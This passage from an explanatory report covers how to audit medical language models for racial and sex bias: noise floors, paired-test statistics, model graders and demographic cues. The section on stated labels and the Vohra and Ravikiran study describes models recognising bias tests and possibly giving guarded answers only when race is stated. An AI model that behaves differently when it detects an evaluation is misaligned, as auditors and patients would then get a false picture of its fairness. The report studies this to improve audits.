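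Race and sex also changed together in the videos, so opposite effects could have canceled out. The trial recruited all its physicians through Stanford email lists and had 25 per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The physicians also knew that a researcher was watching them. Goh and colleagues suggest that this may be why the physicians did better with the Black woman even before GPT-4's help, although an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' decisions. The initial gap was about 16 points, and GPT-4's help left it almost unchanged.

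Members of the public are less able than doctors to spot bad advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom scenarios describing everyday medical problems. The participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different language model, and a control group used their usual sources, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the ten scenarios directly to the models.

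| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one while talking with a participant | Chose the right level of care when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did significantly better. The participants using models chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Command R+ was the weakest model at naming conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation with participants. That difference may be due to chance, but a buyer shouldn't assume that the best model on a test will also be the best in use.

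To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model's reply included the right condition, participants often left it out of their final answer.

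The models averaged 94.9% when working alone, against 34.5% for participants who used them, but part of this gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so they had few chances to be right. The level of care is a fairer comparison because both models and participants had to pick one of five options. On that measure, the models averaged 56.3% alone, still well above the participants who used them.

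Standard tests did not predict these results. The researchers gave each model 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a condition correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer in the matching scenario. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in conversations with the models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results on each scenario showed no relationship to how difficult real people found it.

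The same communication problems could also cause bias, which the trial did not study. In real use, someone who writes fluently about their symptoms gives a model more information than someone writing in a second language. A model could therefore show no gap between two groups on vignettes and still help one of them less. The trial can't show how often this happens, because participants had to speak English. It also used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

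### What a hospital can monitor by itself

Once a model is in use, a hospital can save each recommendation along with what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. It doesn't need the vendor's permission to compare these records across groups.

The most useful comparison is usually between patients who turned out to be equally sick. For a triage model, the hospital can calculate how often the model failed to flag patients who later deteriorated, separately for each group *g*:

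$$\text{miss rate}_g = \Pr[\text{model rated the patient not urgent} \mid \text{patient deteriorated, group } g]$$

Suppose 200 women and 200 men went from the emergency department to intensive care last year, and the model had rated 36 of the women and 20 of the men as not urgent. The miss rates are 18% for women and 10% for men, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Comparing the shares of all women and all men that the model rates as urgent would be less informative, because the two groups may not be equally sick on average.

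Clinicians' reactions are also worth recording. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation*, a review from cosmetic medicine, recommends documenting whether clinicians accept or reject each of the model's recommendations, and regularly comparing override rates by race, ethnicity, gender, age and language. This is sensible advice for other specialties too. But an override rate is hard to interpret alone. If nurses raise the model's urgency level more often for women than for men, they may be correcting a biased model, or they may be more worried about women for no good reason. The hospital would have to review some of those cases to find out.

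*Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI* recommends comparing patients' outcomes across groups after deployment. The hospital also needs figures from before deployment, since the groups probably had unequal outcomes already. If Black patients waited 20 minutes longer than white patients both before and after deployment, the model may not have caused the gap, but it hasn't helped to close it.

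A hospital should repeat its comparisons after every model update, because a model's fairness can change over time. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study using data from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, calls this "fairness drift" and warns that updates designed for the patient population as a whole can affect fairness in unexpected ways. The hospital should also ask the vendor to announce updates in advance.

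### When the records are unequal too

An audit based on outcomes depends on records that show who was really sick. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, give good reason to doubt that records do. They studied emergency visits at Michigan Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess, one of the two hospitals in the study by Jarrett and colleagues. They matched Black and white patients by age, sex, complaint and triage score. The table shows the results for the 94,320 matched visits at Beth Israel Deaconess.

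| Care received | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Blood culture, which detects infection in the blood | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin test, which detects heart damage | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Admission to the hospital | 37.7% | 35.0% |

The pattern was similar in Michigan. Chang and colleagues also repeated the analysis without matching on the triage score, in case nurses had scored Black and white patients differently, and got similar results. They could not examine why doctors ordered each test, so some of the differences may have been medically justified.

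The differences are small, but they can distort an audit. Suppose a Black patient has a blood infection, no doctor orders a culture, and the patient recovers slowly at home. The record shows no infection. If a model had rated this patient as not urgent, the audit would count the rating as correct. The more often doctors fail to test patients in one group, the more of the model's errors the audit misses in that group, and the fairer the model looks.

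Hospital delays can also affect outcomes. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) examined visits to one American emergency department from 2011 to 2019. Black patients were more likely than white patients to have a long stay in the department before admission. If the wait made some of them worse, their deterioration partly reflects their care, and a model could hardly have predicted it from their condition on arrival.

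Auditors can reduce these problems by choosing outcomes that are hard to overlook. A death nearly always appears in the record, whether or not a doctor ordered a blood culture. Transfer to intensive care is a less reliable measure because it depends on a doctor's decision. The cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied shows how much this choice matters, because it looked fair only when they measured costs.

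### Few cases, and harm before the evidence

Serious outcomes are rare, which makes bias against small groups hard to detect. Suppose a hospital treats 50,000 emergency patients a year, 2% of them deteriorate, and 3% belong to a particular minority. It will see about 30 deteriorations in that group each year. If the model misses 10% of deteriorating patients overall, it should miss about three in the group. Six misses would be twice the usual rate, yet chance alone would produce six or more in about one year out of 14. The hospital might need several years of data to be sure of a problem, and the model could be missing too many of the group's patients throughout that time.

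Hospitals can pool their records, but only if they use similar configurations of the same model. Jarrett and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem, because researchers can add "homeless" to any patient's summary instead of waiting for enough homeless patients to arrive.

The most serious objection to monitoring is that it detects a model's misses only after they have affected patients. A hospital can avoid much of this harm by first running the model silently, saving its recommendations for real patients without showing them to staff. The hospital can then compare the recommendations with what happened. Silent running also prevents the model's warnings from changing the outcomes used to judge them. Otherwise, when staff act on a warning and treat a patient quickly, the patient may never deteriorate, and the warning then looks like a false alarm.

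Silent running can't show how staff would react to the advice. To find out, a hospital could copy the trial design of Goh and colleagues and show its own doctors the same case with different actors. It could also include several cases and vary race and sex separately. This would put no patients at risk.

### Benchmarks as a first screen

People who favor evidence from real use generally accept that testing should start before then. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* recommends auditing every model before deployment and monitoring it afterward. Bean and colleagues criticize the heavy reliance on benchmarks, but used written scenarios themselves to avoid putting anyone at risk. They suggest moving to more realistic conditions once models succeed in such experiments.

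Their results also support using benchmarks to reject weak models. For naming relevant conditions, the models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores in all 30 combinations of model and scenario. An exam score may therefore be a rough upper limit on how well people will do with a model, which makes a low score a good reason to drop it. A high score is little help in predicting how the model will do in use.

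The argument is weaker for bias, because a gap on a benchmark could shrink in use if clinicians corrected the model's mistakes. But a hospital shouldn't count on that, since doctors' reviews did little to correct the cost-based algorithm.

Testing a model on past records isn't enough either. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* warns that a model that looks fair on old data may behave differently after deployment, for example because the patient population has changed. A hospital choosing among three bidders could use a benchmark to drop any model with a large, consistent gap against one group. It could then test the remaining models on its old records and run the best one silently for a few months before letting staff see its advice.

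## Is a measured difference bias or ordinary variation?

When an answer changes in a paired test, the cause may be the patient's identity or the model's ordinary variation. To tell which, an auditor needs many paired tests and the noise floor, which is how often answers change when the patient's identity stays the same. Many published audits don't report the noise floor.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

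A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "admit" has a probability of 60% and "discharge" 40%, the model will recommend discharge for the same patient in about two runs out of five. Early words also affect later ones, so a reply that starts by discussing the patient's anxiety may end with a different plan from one that starts with the patient's heart.

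A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable word, so the answers should be identical, but on a vendor's service they often aren't. Vendors process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change the choice between two almost equally probable words. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, cite research in which hardware and batching alone changed a model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Engineers can remove this source of variation with some loss of speed, but a customer can't make a vendor do so.

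Vendors also update models without renaming them. An auditor who tests the male versions on Monday and the female versions on Friday could be comparing two different models. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise mixing the male and female versions in random order and recording the time of each query.

### Measuring the noise floor

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the noise floor of a clinical agent, which is how often its decisions differed between runs with identical prompts. The agent, a model that works through a case in several steps, assigned an urgency level, ordered tests, read the results, decided about admission and intensive care, prescribed drugs and planned the follow-up. The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times and compared every pair of runs on six decisions, giving 45 comparisons per case for each decision. The decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons,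 or 8.7%.

They repeated the test on five more models, and the floors of all six ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They also tried temperature 0 on the models they could control. The last row of the table shows an extra model that they used only to check what temperature 0 does on a vendor's service.

| Model | Where it ran | Floor at usual settings | Floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Researchers' computer | 2.5% | 0% |
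| Claude Sonnet | Vendor's service | 6.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Vendor's service | 8.7% | Not tested |
| Mistral 7B | Researchers' computer | 9.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Researchers' computer | 21.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Researchers' computer | 23.7% | 2.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Vendor's service | 10.0% | 2.4% |

Neither size nor vendor predicted the floor. Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, the two smallest models, were at opposite ends of the range. The floor also varied by decision. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The researchers gave the model no criteria for the second decision, so the vagueness of the question may explain some of the disagreement.

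Haiku gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all the noise came from the other 21. These were presumably the borderline cases, where a patient's race or sex is also most likely to change the answer. An auditor who picks borderline cases to make bias easier to find should therefore expect more noise too.

Asking five times and taking the majority answer removed 39% of Haiku's noise. But majority voting and temperature 0 both change what the auditor is testing. If the hospital's product gives each patient one randomly sampled answer, the auditor should test single random answers too. At temperature 0, a cue that lowers the chance of admission from 51% to 49% flips the answer every time, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% never does.

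Sixteen cases are too few to give a precise floor for any model, and an earlier run with only four cases put Haiku's floor at 13.6%. A hospital therefore has to measure the floor of its own configuration. This is inexpensive, as the ten runs of all 16 cases took 800 model calls.

The lack of a floor matters a lot for EQUITRIAGE's flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8%, some of which may have been mostly noise. It matters less for the *Nature Medicine* audit. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, that team reran 100 vignettes five times and found no significant difference between the runs. They correctly object that individual answers could still have changed often while the totals stayed the same, but the audit's main findings were about totals, such as how often a model recommended imaging for high-income patients, so stable totals are the right check.

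### A large bias can hide in a flip rate

It's tempting to subtract the noise floor from the flip rate and call the remainder bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this fails. For a yes-or-no decision about one case, the expected flip rate *d* between two versions of the patient, *a* and *b*, is

$$d = \frac{f_a + f_b}{2} + (p_a - p_b)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability of a yes for each version, and *f* is that version's noise floor, 2*p*(1 − *p*). The bias appears only in squared form, which makes it look small.

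In the made-up chest-pain example, the model keeps the patient in the hospital 90% of the time if he is white and 70% if he is Black. The noise floor is 18% for the white patient and 42% for the Black patient, an average of 30%. The 20-point difference in treatment adds only 4 points to that average, for a flip rate of 34%. A 10-point difference would add only 1 point. An auditor who measured the floor only on the Black patient would find a flip rate below the floor and might conclude that the model was fair.

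As with EQUITRIAGE, an auditor learns more from the direction of the flips, since noise alone should not favor either group.

### Changing any words at all

Rerunning the identical prompt may still understate ordinary variation, because a model can also react to harmless changes in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam vignettes, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed 14.1%.

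They also reexamined 100 medical vignettes that other researchers had altered by swapping or removing the patient's gender or by making the writing more hesitant or more colorful. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each. In 14 of the 24 combinations of alteration, question and model, the answers shifted more than they did in reruns of the same prompt. But 12 of those 14 shifts were not detectably larger than the shifts produced by paraphrases of similar length. The method can detect a strong effect, since the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers when Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male.

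The same check casts doubt on an older finding. When Yang and colleagues repeated the original Q-Pain experiment with GPT-2, five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant. For four of those five, paraphrasing alone also had a significant effect.

The models may still be biased despite these results. A paraphrase can slightly change the meaning of a medical case, which raises the baseline that a real effect must exceed, and 100 vignettes is a small sample. Comparing only the amount of change also misses its direction. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model read short biographies and had to choose between "professor" and "nurse". Swapping the person's gender changed its choice only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but the swap consistently made "professor" less likely for women. Yang and colleagues detected this from the model's internal scores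 for the two answers, which many vendors of closed models don't provide.

Some effects are so large that noise hardly matters. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), rerunning the same prompts on a triage benchmark changed the results by 1.1 percentage points on average, while the influences being studied changed them by 15.0.

### Two hundred paired tests

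Suppose a hospital runs 200 paired tests of a triage model and the answer flips in 24. The woman gets the less urgent level in 17 of these, and the man does in 7. This might be bias against women, but if the noise floor is 10%, about 20 flips would be expected even without bias.

To test the direction, the auditor can treat each flip as a coin toss and ask how often 24 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 17 to 7. Statisticians call this the sign test, or the exact McNemar test:

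$$p = 2\sum_{k=17}^{24}\binom{24}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.064$$

A fair model would produce a split this uneven in about one of every 16 audits. That probability, about 0.06, is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the hospital has reason to run more tests but not to announce a finding.

How many more depends on the smallest difference the hospital wants to find. The net difference here is 10 pairs out of 200, or 5 percentage points. If *q* is the share of pairs that flip and *δ* is the net difference, the number of pairs needed to detect it 80% of the time is approximately

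$$n \approx \frac{2.80^2 \times q}{\delta^2}$$

The 2.80 combines the 5% threshold for significance with the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 10% of pairs flip and the hospital wants to detect a difference of 2 points, it needs 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0004 = 1,960 pairs. With 200 pairs, the minimum detectable difference is about 6 points. An audit of that size could easily fail to detect that a model gives 3 in 100 women a less urgent level than it should.

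Asking the same questions repeatedly helps up to a point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation in test scores into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

Prediction variance comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Averaging repeated answers reduces it, but doesn't reduce data variance, which comes from the choice of questions. On a 164-question programming test, a typical comparison of two models needed a gap of 11 points to reach significance. When Wang compared the models question by question and averaged repeated answers, a gap of 2 to 4 points was enough. Although Wang compared models, the same reasoning applies to a paired test that compares two patients with the same case.

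### Counting cases and comparisons

An auditor who sends a model one chest-pain vignette 1,000 times learns a lot about its answers to that vignette, but almost nothing about how it handles chest pain in general. The case should therefore be the unit of analysis, with the repeated answers to each case averaged before any significance test. Otherwise the error bars will be too short, which seems to be a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct error bars would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as long.

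Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. If a model is perfectly fair and the auditor runs 20 independent comparisons at the 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Holm method reduces this chance by making the threshold stricter. With seven comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, the next below 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies either method to every comparison the user has run, which prevents users from correcting only for the comparisons they choose to report.

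Correcting for multiple comparisons can also hide real bias. The more comparisons an auditor adds, the stronger the evidence each one needs, so a vendor that wanted a clean result could test dozens of groups it had no worries about. The auditor should decide which comparisons to correct together before seeing any of the model's answers.

A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the model treats both groups alike, though reports often conclude that it does. To show equivalence, the auditor sets a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless, and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. In the 200 paired tests, the interval for the net difference runs from about 1 to 9 percentage points. With a margin of 5 points, the hospital has shown neither bias nor equivalence and needs more data.

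### The November 2026 pain audit

Doctors in the United States have long given minority patients less pain treatment than white patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews tested whether language models do the same and followed most of the advice above.

Young and Matthews began with four small models and six cases of acute pain, such as a broken thigh bone and a migraine. In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating. Two models repeated that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers. A model that copies a number can't show bias, so they replaced the ratings with descriptions of behavior, such as pacing the room.

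They then varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name, and used two names per group. Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone's pain slightly higher than a white man's. Nearly all of this came from one name. The other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh. Had Greg Baker been the only white man in the test, the audit might have reported a racial difference that was really a quirk about one name. (They didn't test the difference between the two names formally.)

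The main study covered 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a range of open models. Fourteen of the models also answered the 50 clinician-written Q-Pain vignettes, which matter most here because six cases are too few for any comparison to remain statistically significant after correction. Young and Matthews collected 58,080 responses and compared white men with each of seven other groups on pain ratings and opioid decisions, making 1,386 comparisons.

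Before correction for multiple testing, 25 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05. If the models were fair, chance alone could have produced up to about 69. After correction across the whole study, none was significant. Changing the patient's identity typically altered an answer only half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt did.

Six differences survived when Young and Matthews corrected within each configuration separately, and all six favored Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gpt-oss 120B and Beam rated some Black patients' pain about 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than a white man's on a scale of 0 to 10. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek also offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that training may have taught models to respond carefully when a prompt states someone's race. A hospital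 considering only DeepSeek should give the six results more weight than the finding that no differences survived study-wide correction, because it has no reason to correct for 23 configurations it will never use.

The evidence of equal treatment is strong for pain ratings. Every difference was equivalent to zero within one point, which is half the change doctors consider meaningful. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The evidence is less certain for opioid decisions, as the table shows.

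| Decision on the Q-Pain cases | Comparisons | Equivalent within 10 percentage points | Equivalent within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer an opioid | 238 | 229 | 170 |
| Recommend the high dose | 238 | 222 | 118 |

The study can't rule out a gap of more than 5 points for about half the high-dose comparisons. The first study, with only six cases, couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 points.

Some of the equality may also come from the test. Llama 3.2 gave each of the six cases a single pain rating no matter who the patient was, which could mean that it is fair or that it matches symptoms to a number mechanically. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered an opioid to white men at least 95% of the time, so the decision was probably too easy to reveal much bias. The reference answer to all 50 cases is a low dose of an opioid, so they can't show whether a model is fair in cases where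 it should refuse opioids.

The models gave short, structured answers to a single English wording of the prompt. None of the three commercial models was its vendor's strongest. Young and Matthews did not preregister the study and wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results. No clinician reviewed the six cases they wrote themselves.

The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. For the same white man, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 in 93%. The finding of no detectable bias is fairly convincing for pain ratings in this kind of prompt, but it isn't evidence that the models are unbiased on other tasks. Earlier in 2026, the same two researchers had found that models from DeepSeek and Google gave women less urgent triage levels than men.

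### A fifth of answers changed

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 medical exam questions. They then repeated each question six times, with a different opening phrase each time that described the patient as a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Of the 5,400 answers to the repeated questions, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the model's answer to the original question.

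They don't report a noise floor, although they queried the models at a temperature of 0.7, at which some answers would have changed anyway. Their records include ten repeat runs of every question, so they could probably calculate a floor without querying the models again. Until they do, nobody can tell how much of the 20.3% is a response to race or sex. Noise would account for all of it if the floor were as high as Phi-3 Mini's, but very little if it were as low as Qwen3 4B's.

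The added phrases also caused problems. The software gave the patient's age as 45 unless the question opened with an age, and it put the new description in front of the old one without removing it. One prompt about a 25-year-old woman with double vision therefore began by describing a 45-year-old white man. If a model's answer changes on such a prompt, the contradictory descriptions may be the cause, rather than bias. Even a sensible phrase adds words to the original question, the same problem as in Aljohani and colleagues' triage audit. Comparing the Black versions directly with the white ones would have removed much of this problem, since both have an added phrase.

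The pattern across models also fits a general lack of stability. OpenBioLLM 8B, the least accurate model, changed the most answers, and MedGemma 27B, the most accurate, changed the fewest. A model that is guessing will change its answer after even a slight change in the input. The six models' reported rates range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. Each model answered the same number of questions, so the overall rate should equal that average, but the reported overall rate is different. The rates may use different definitions, but Deb Purkayastha and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

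They also used GPT-4o mini to search the models' explanations for stereotypes. It flagged 3,128, of which 1,932 fell into the category "other", and no clinician checked any of them.

### When a model grades the answers

Using one model to grade another saves experts a lot of time, but it adds another source of error. The grader may be inconsistent, or it may make consistent errors that look like bias in the model being tested.

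Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models grade thousands of answers to questions about mental health. For each answer, the graders decided whether it advised the patient to manage at home, to seek medical care, or to get tests or see a specialist. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

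Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one verdict is rare. If two graders each flag 20 of 1,000 answers but never the same ones, they agree on 96% of the answers, yet kappa is slightly below zero.

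The average kappa was 0.118, while many researchers expect at least 0.60 from human graders. Llama's and OLMo's verdicts about tests and specialists matched 97.6% of the time, but their kappa was zero because nearly all of both models' verdicts were "no" and the exceptions did not match.

The choice of grader could reverse a conclusion. When OLMo was the grader, one model's answers were graded as telling patients to seek care more often when their messages lacked detail. When Qwen graded the same answers, the result was the opposite, and both results were statistically significant. This comparison was about writing style, and the graders found no significant differences in treatment advice by gender or race. But writing style can hint at a patient's education or first language, so the same reversal could mislead a bias audit. Liu and colleagues recommend using several graders and publishing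 how well they agree. The graders in the study had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and stronger models would probably agree more.

Graders can agree because they all make the same mistakes, so it's better to check them against experts. *Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases* (Ansari, Fanous and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,146 answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the ChatGPT red-teaming workshop. Medical reviewers had labeled 72 of the answers as biased. Four models then classified every answer as biased or not.

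Most of the answers the graders flagged as biased were false positives. The experts had also called only about 12% to 49% of them biased, depending on the grader and the model it graded. The main reason is that biased answers were rare. In one test, GPT-4o correctly flagged 58% of GPT-4's biased answers and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. But because only about 5% of the answers were biased, false positives outnumbered correct flags by more than three to one.

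The accuracy of the graders' flags depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Ansari and colleagues told GPT-4o to work through the material in manageable parts, summarizing and analyzing as it went, 87% of its flags were correct. With the other prompts they tried, including one that told it to think step by step, no more than 21% were. With the same instruction that worked best for GPT-4o, only 24% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's flags were correct. An auditor couldn't have guessed which wording would work for which model, and all four models used as graders are now old, so the best prompt may not work on newer ones.

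The only way to find out whether the grader is accurate is to test it first on a sample of answers that clinicians have labeled. The auditor should also compare the grader's false alarm rates across patient groups. If the grader wrongly flags stereotypes more often in answers that mention a Black patient, the audit will show a racial gap that the model under test doesn't have. For simple questions, such as whether an answer recommends a scan, the auditor can prevent this by deleting the patient's race and sex from the answer before grading.

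## Do the test cases capture unfair treatment?

An auditor may learn little about unfair treatment even after running thousands of paired tests and carefully measuring the noise floor. The tests may signal a patient's identity in a way that never occurs in real records or messages, and so miss bias that real ones would trigger. They may also use cases in which treating the two patients differently is good medicine.

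### Labels, names and dialect

Most medical audits state the patient's race or sex. This is realistic for some products, such as hospital software that copies the race and sex fields from the record into the prompt. But people who type their symptoms into a chatbot rarely start by stating their race. The model may infer it from a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation, and auditors have usually assumed that it doesn't matter which of these cues a test uses.

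In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts. The medical prompts combined 185 symptom descriptions with 24 ways of asking whether to get care, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. Other prompts asked for salary or legal advice. Three models answered with yes, no or a number.

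The researchers also asked the models to guess the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models guessed "Black" when the prompt contained a cue suggesting that the user was Black.

| Cue | Example | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | A memory note that the user is a Black male | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| First name | A memory note that the user is called Tyrone | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names | 4.7% to 11.2% |
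| Dialect | The message rewritten in African American English | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Earlier conversation | A Black American's past chat with a model | About 0.2% | 0.1% to 1.7% |

The choice of cue often changed which group appeared to have an advantage. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another for white users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Cues conflicted in the same way over men and women, also in eight of the nine combinations. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time for race and 23% of the time for sex.

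The racial differences on the medical questions were modest. Depending on the cue, GPT-5.2 told Black users to get care from 0.7% less often to 7.7% more often than white users. The type of cue mattered more than the race it signaled. In a rerun of 150 medical questions, GPT-5.2's share of yes answers ranged from 72% to 92% across the types of cue, including no cue. An auditor should therefore never compare a patient identified by name with one identified only by a label.

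Dialect gave the most unusual results. The third model, OLMo 2 7B, never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black. Yet the dialect made it recommend care about 8% more often and suggest salaries about 8% lower. It was apparently reacting to the wording, with no detectable guess about race. That makes little difference to a Black user who writes this way and gets different advice. (The comparison is looser than the others, because the "white" version was just standard English with no cue.)

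*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely signals only one attribute. It can also suggest age, class or a foreign background. A model can also respond unusually to one particular name, as the pain audit found with Greg Baker.

### Why a stated label may prompt a guarded answer

Developers train models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race or sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* gives this as a reason to test names as well as labels, since a label might trigger caution that a name would not. A model could look fair in an audit that relies on labels but behave differently with real messages. The paper's own audit found no significant bias with either cue after correction, so the concern is plausible but doesn't apply everywhere.

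Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether models recognize a bias test. They put names that suggested different races and sexes on job applications, loan files and emergency cases, then gave these to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated cases one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four cases side by side.

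When the four cases were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they did the same when the cases differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so they may have been reacting to the repeated text and not to race. When the four cases also differed in quality, the models mentioned a bias test only 2% of the time, and for single cases they never did. These results are reassuring for ordinary paired tests, in which the model sees each version in a separate conversation, but less so for an audit that puts near-identical patients next to each other.

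In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, which could be due to chance. Anyone who shows a triage model several patients at once should therefore shuffle their order.

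In one of the researchers' own checks, which used reworded instructions, the models seemed to rate applicants with Black names 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the schedule had paired those names with weaker applications more often, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications. Giving every name to every case equally often avoids this problem.

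The triage result is strong for ratings and weak for rankings. Ratings for Black and white names differed by 0.003 points, with a confidence interval that reached only about 0.02 points either way. In the rankings, the study could reliably detect only shifts of about a quarter of a position or more. The study also used just twelve emergency cases.

The models may not have inferred race from the names either. Vohra and Ravikiran took their names from the same database as one of the lists used by Tonneau and colleagues, and GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for fewer than 9% of the prompts with Black first names from that list. The five models in the newer study may be better at inferring race from names, but nobody measured this. Before concluding from a name-based test that a model is fair, an auditor should ask the model, in a separate conversation, to guess the patient's race.

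### How patients and clinicians write

Patients also differ in how they write, and a model may respond to that. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took 61 questions from cancer patients and 147 health questions from a Reddit forum and altered them in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts. For example, they added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or made the tone more hesitant or more dramatic. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised each patient. The researchers measured how much more often the advice changed after these alterations than when they reran the original message.

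The models' advice about whether to manage the problem at home changed 6.4 percentage points more often when messages had extra spaces, 7.0 points more often with typos and 12.9 points more often with dramatic language. Many of these changes were toward less care. On average, models wrongly told patients to manage at home about 4 percentage points more often when messages were altered. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

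If ordinary typos have this effect, a patient who writes in a second language could get worse advice from a model that passes every test with stated labels. The evidence is indirect, though, because a program added the typos and no patients with limited English took part. A small model, Llama 3 8B, both wrote the hesitant and dramatic versions and classified the advice, so it could have introduced errors at either stage. Yang and colleagues' work on paraphrases is another reason for caution, since harmless rewording often changes answers about as much as these edits do.

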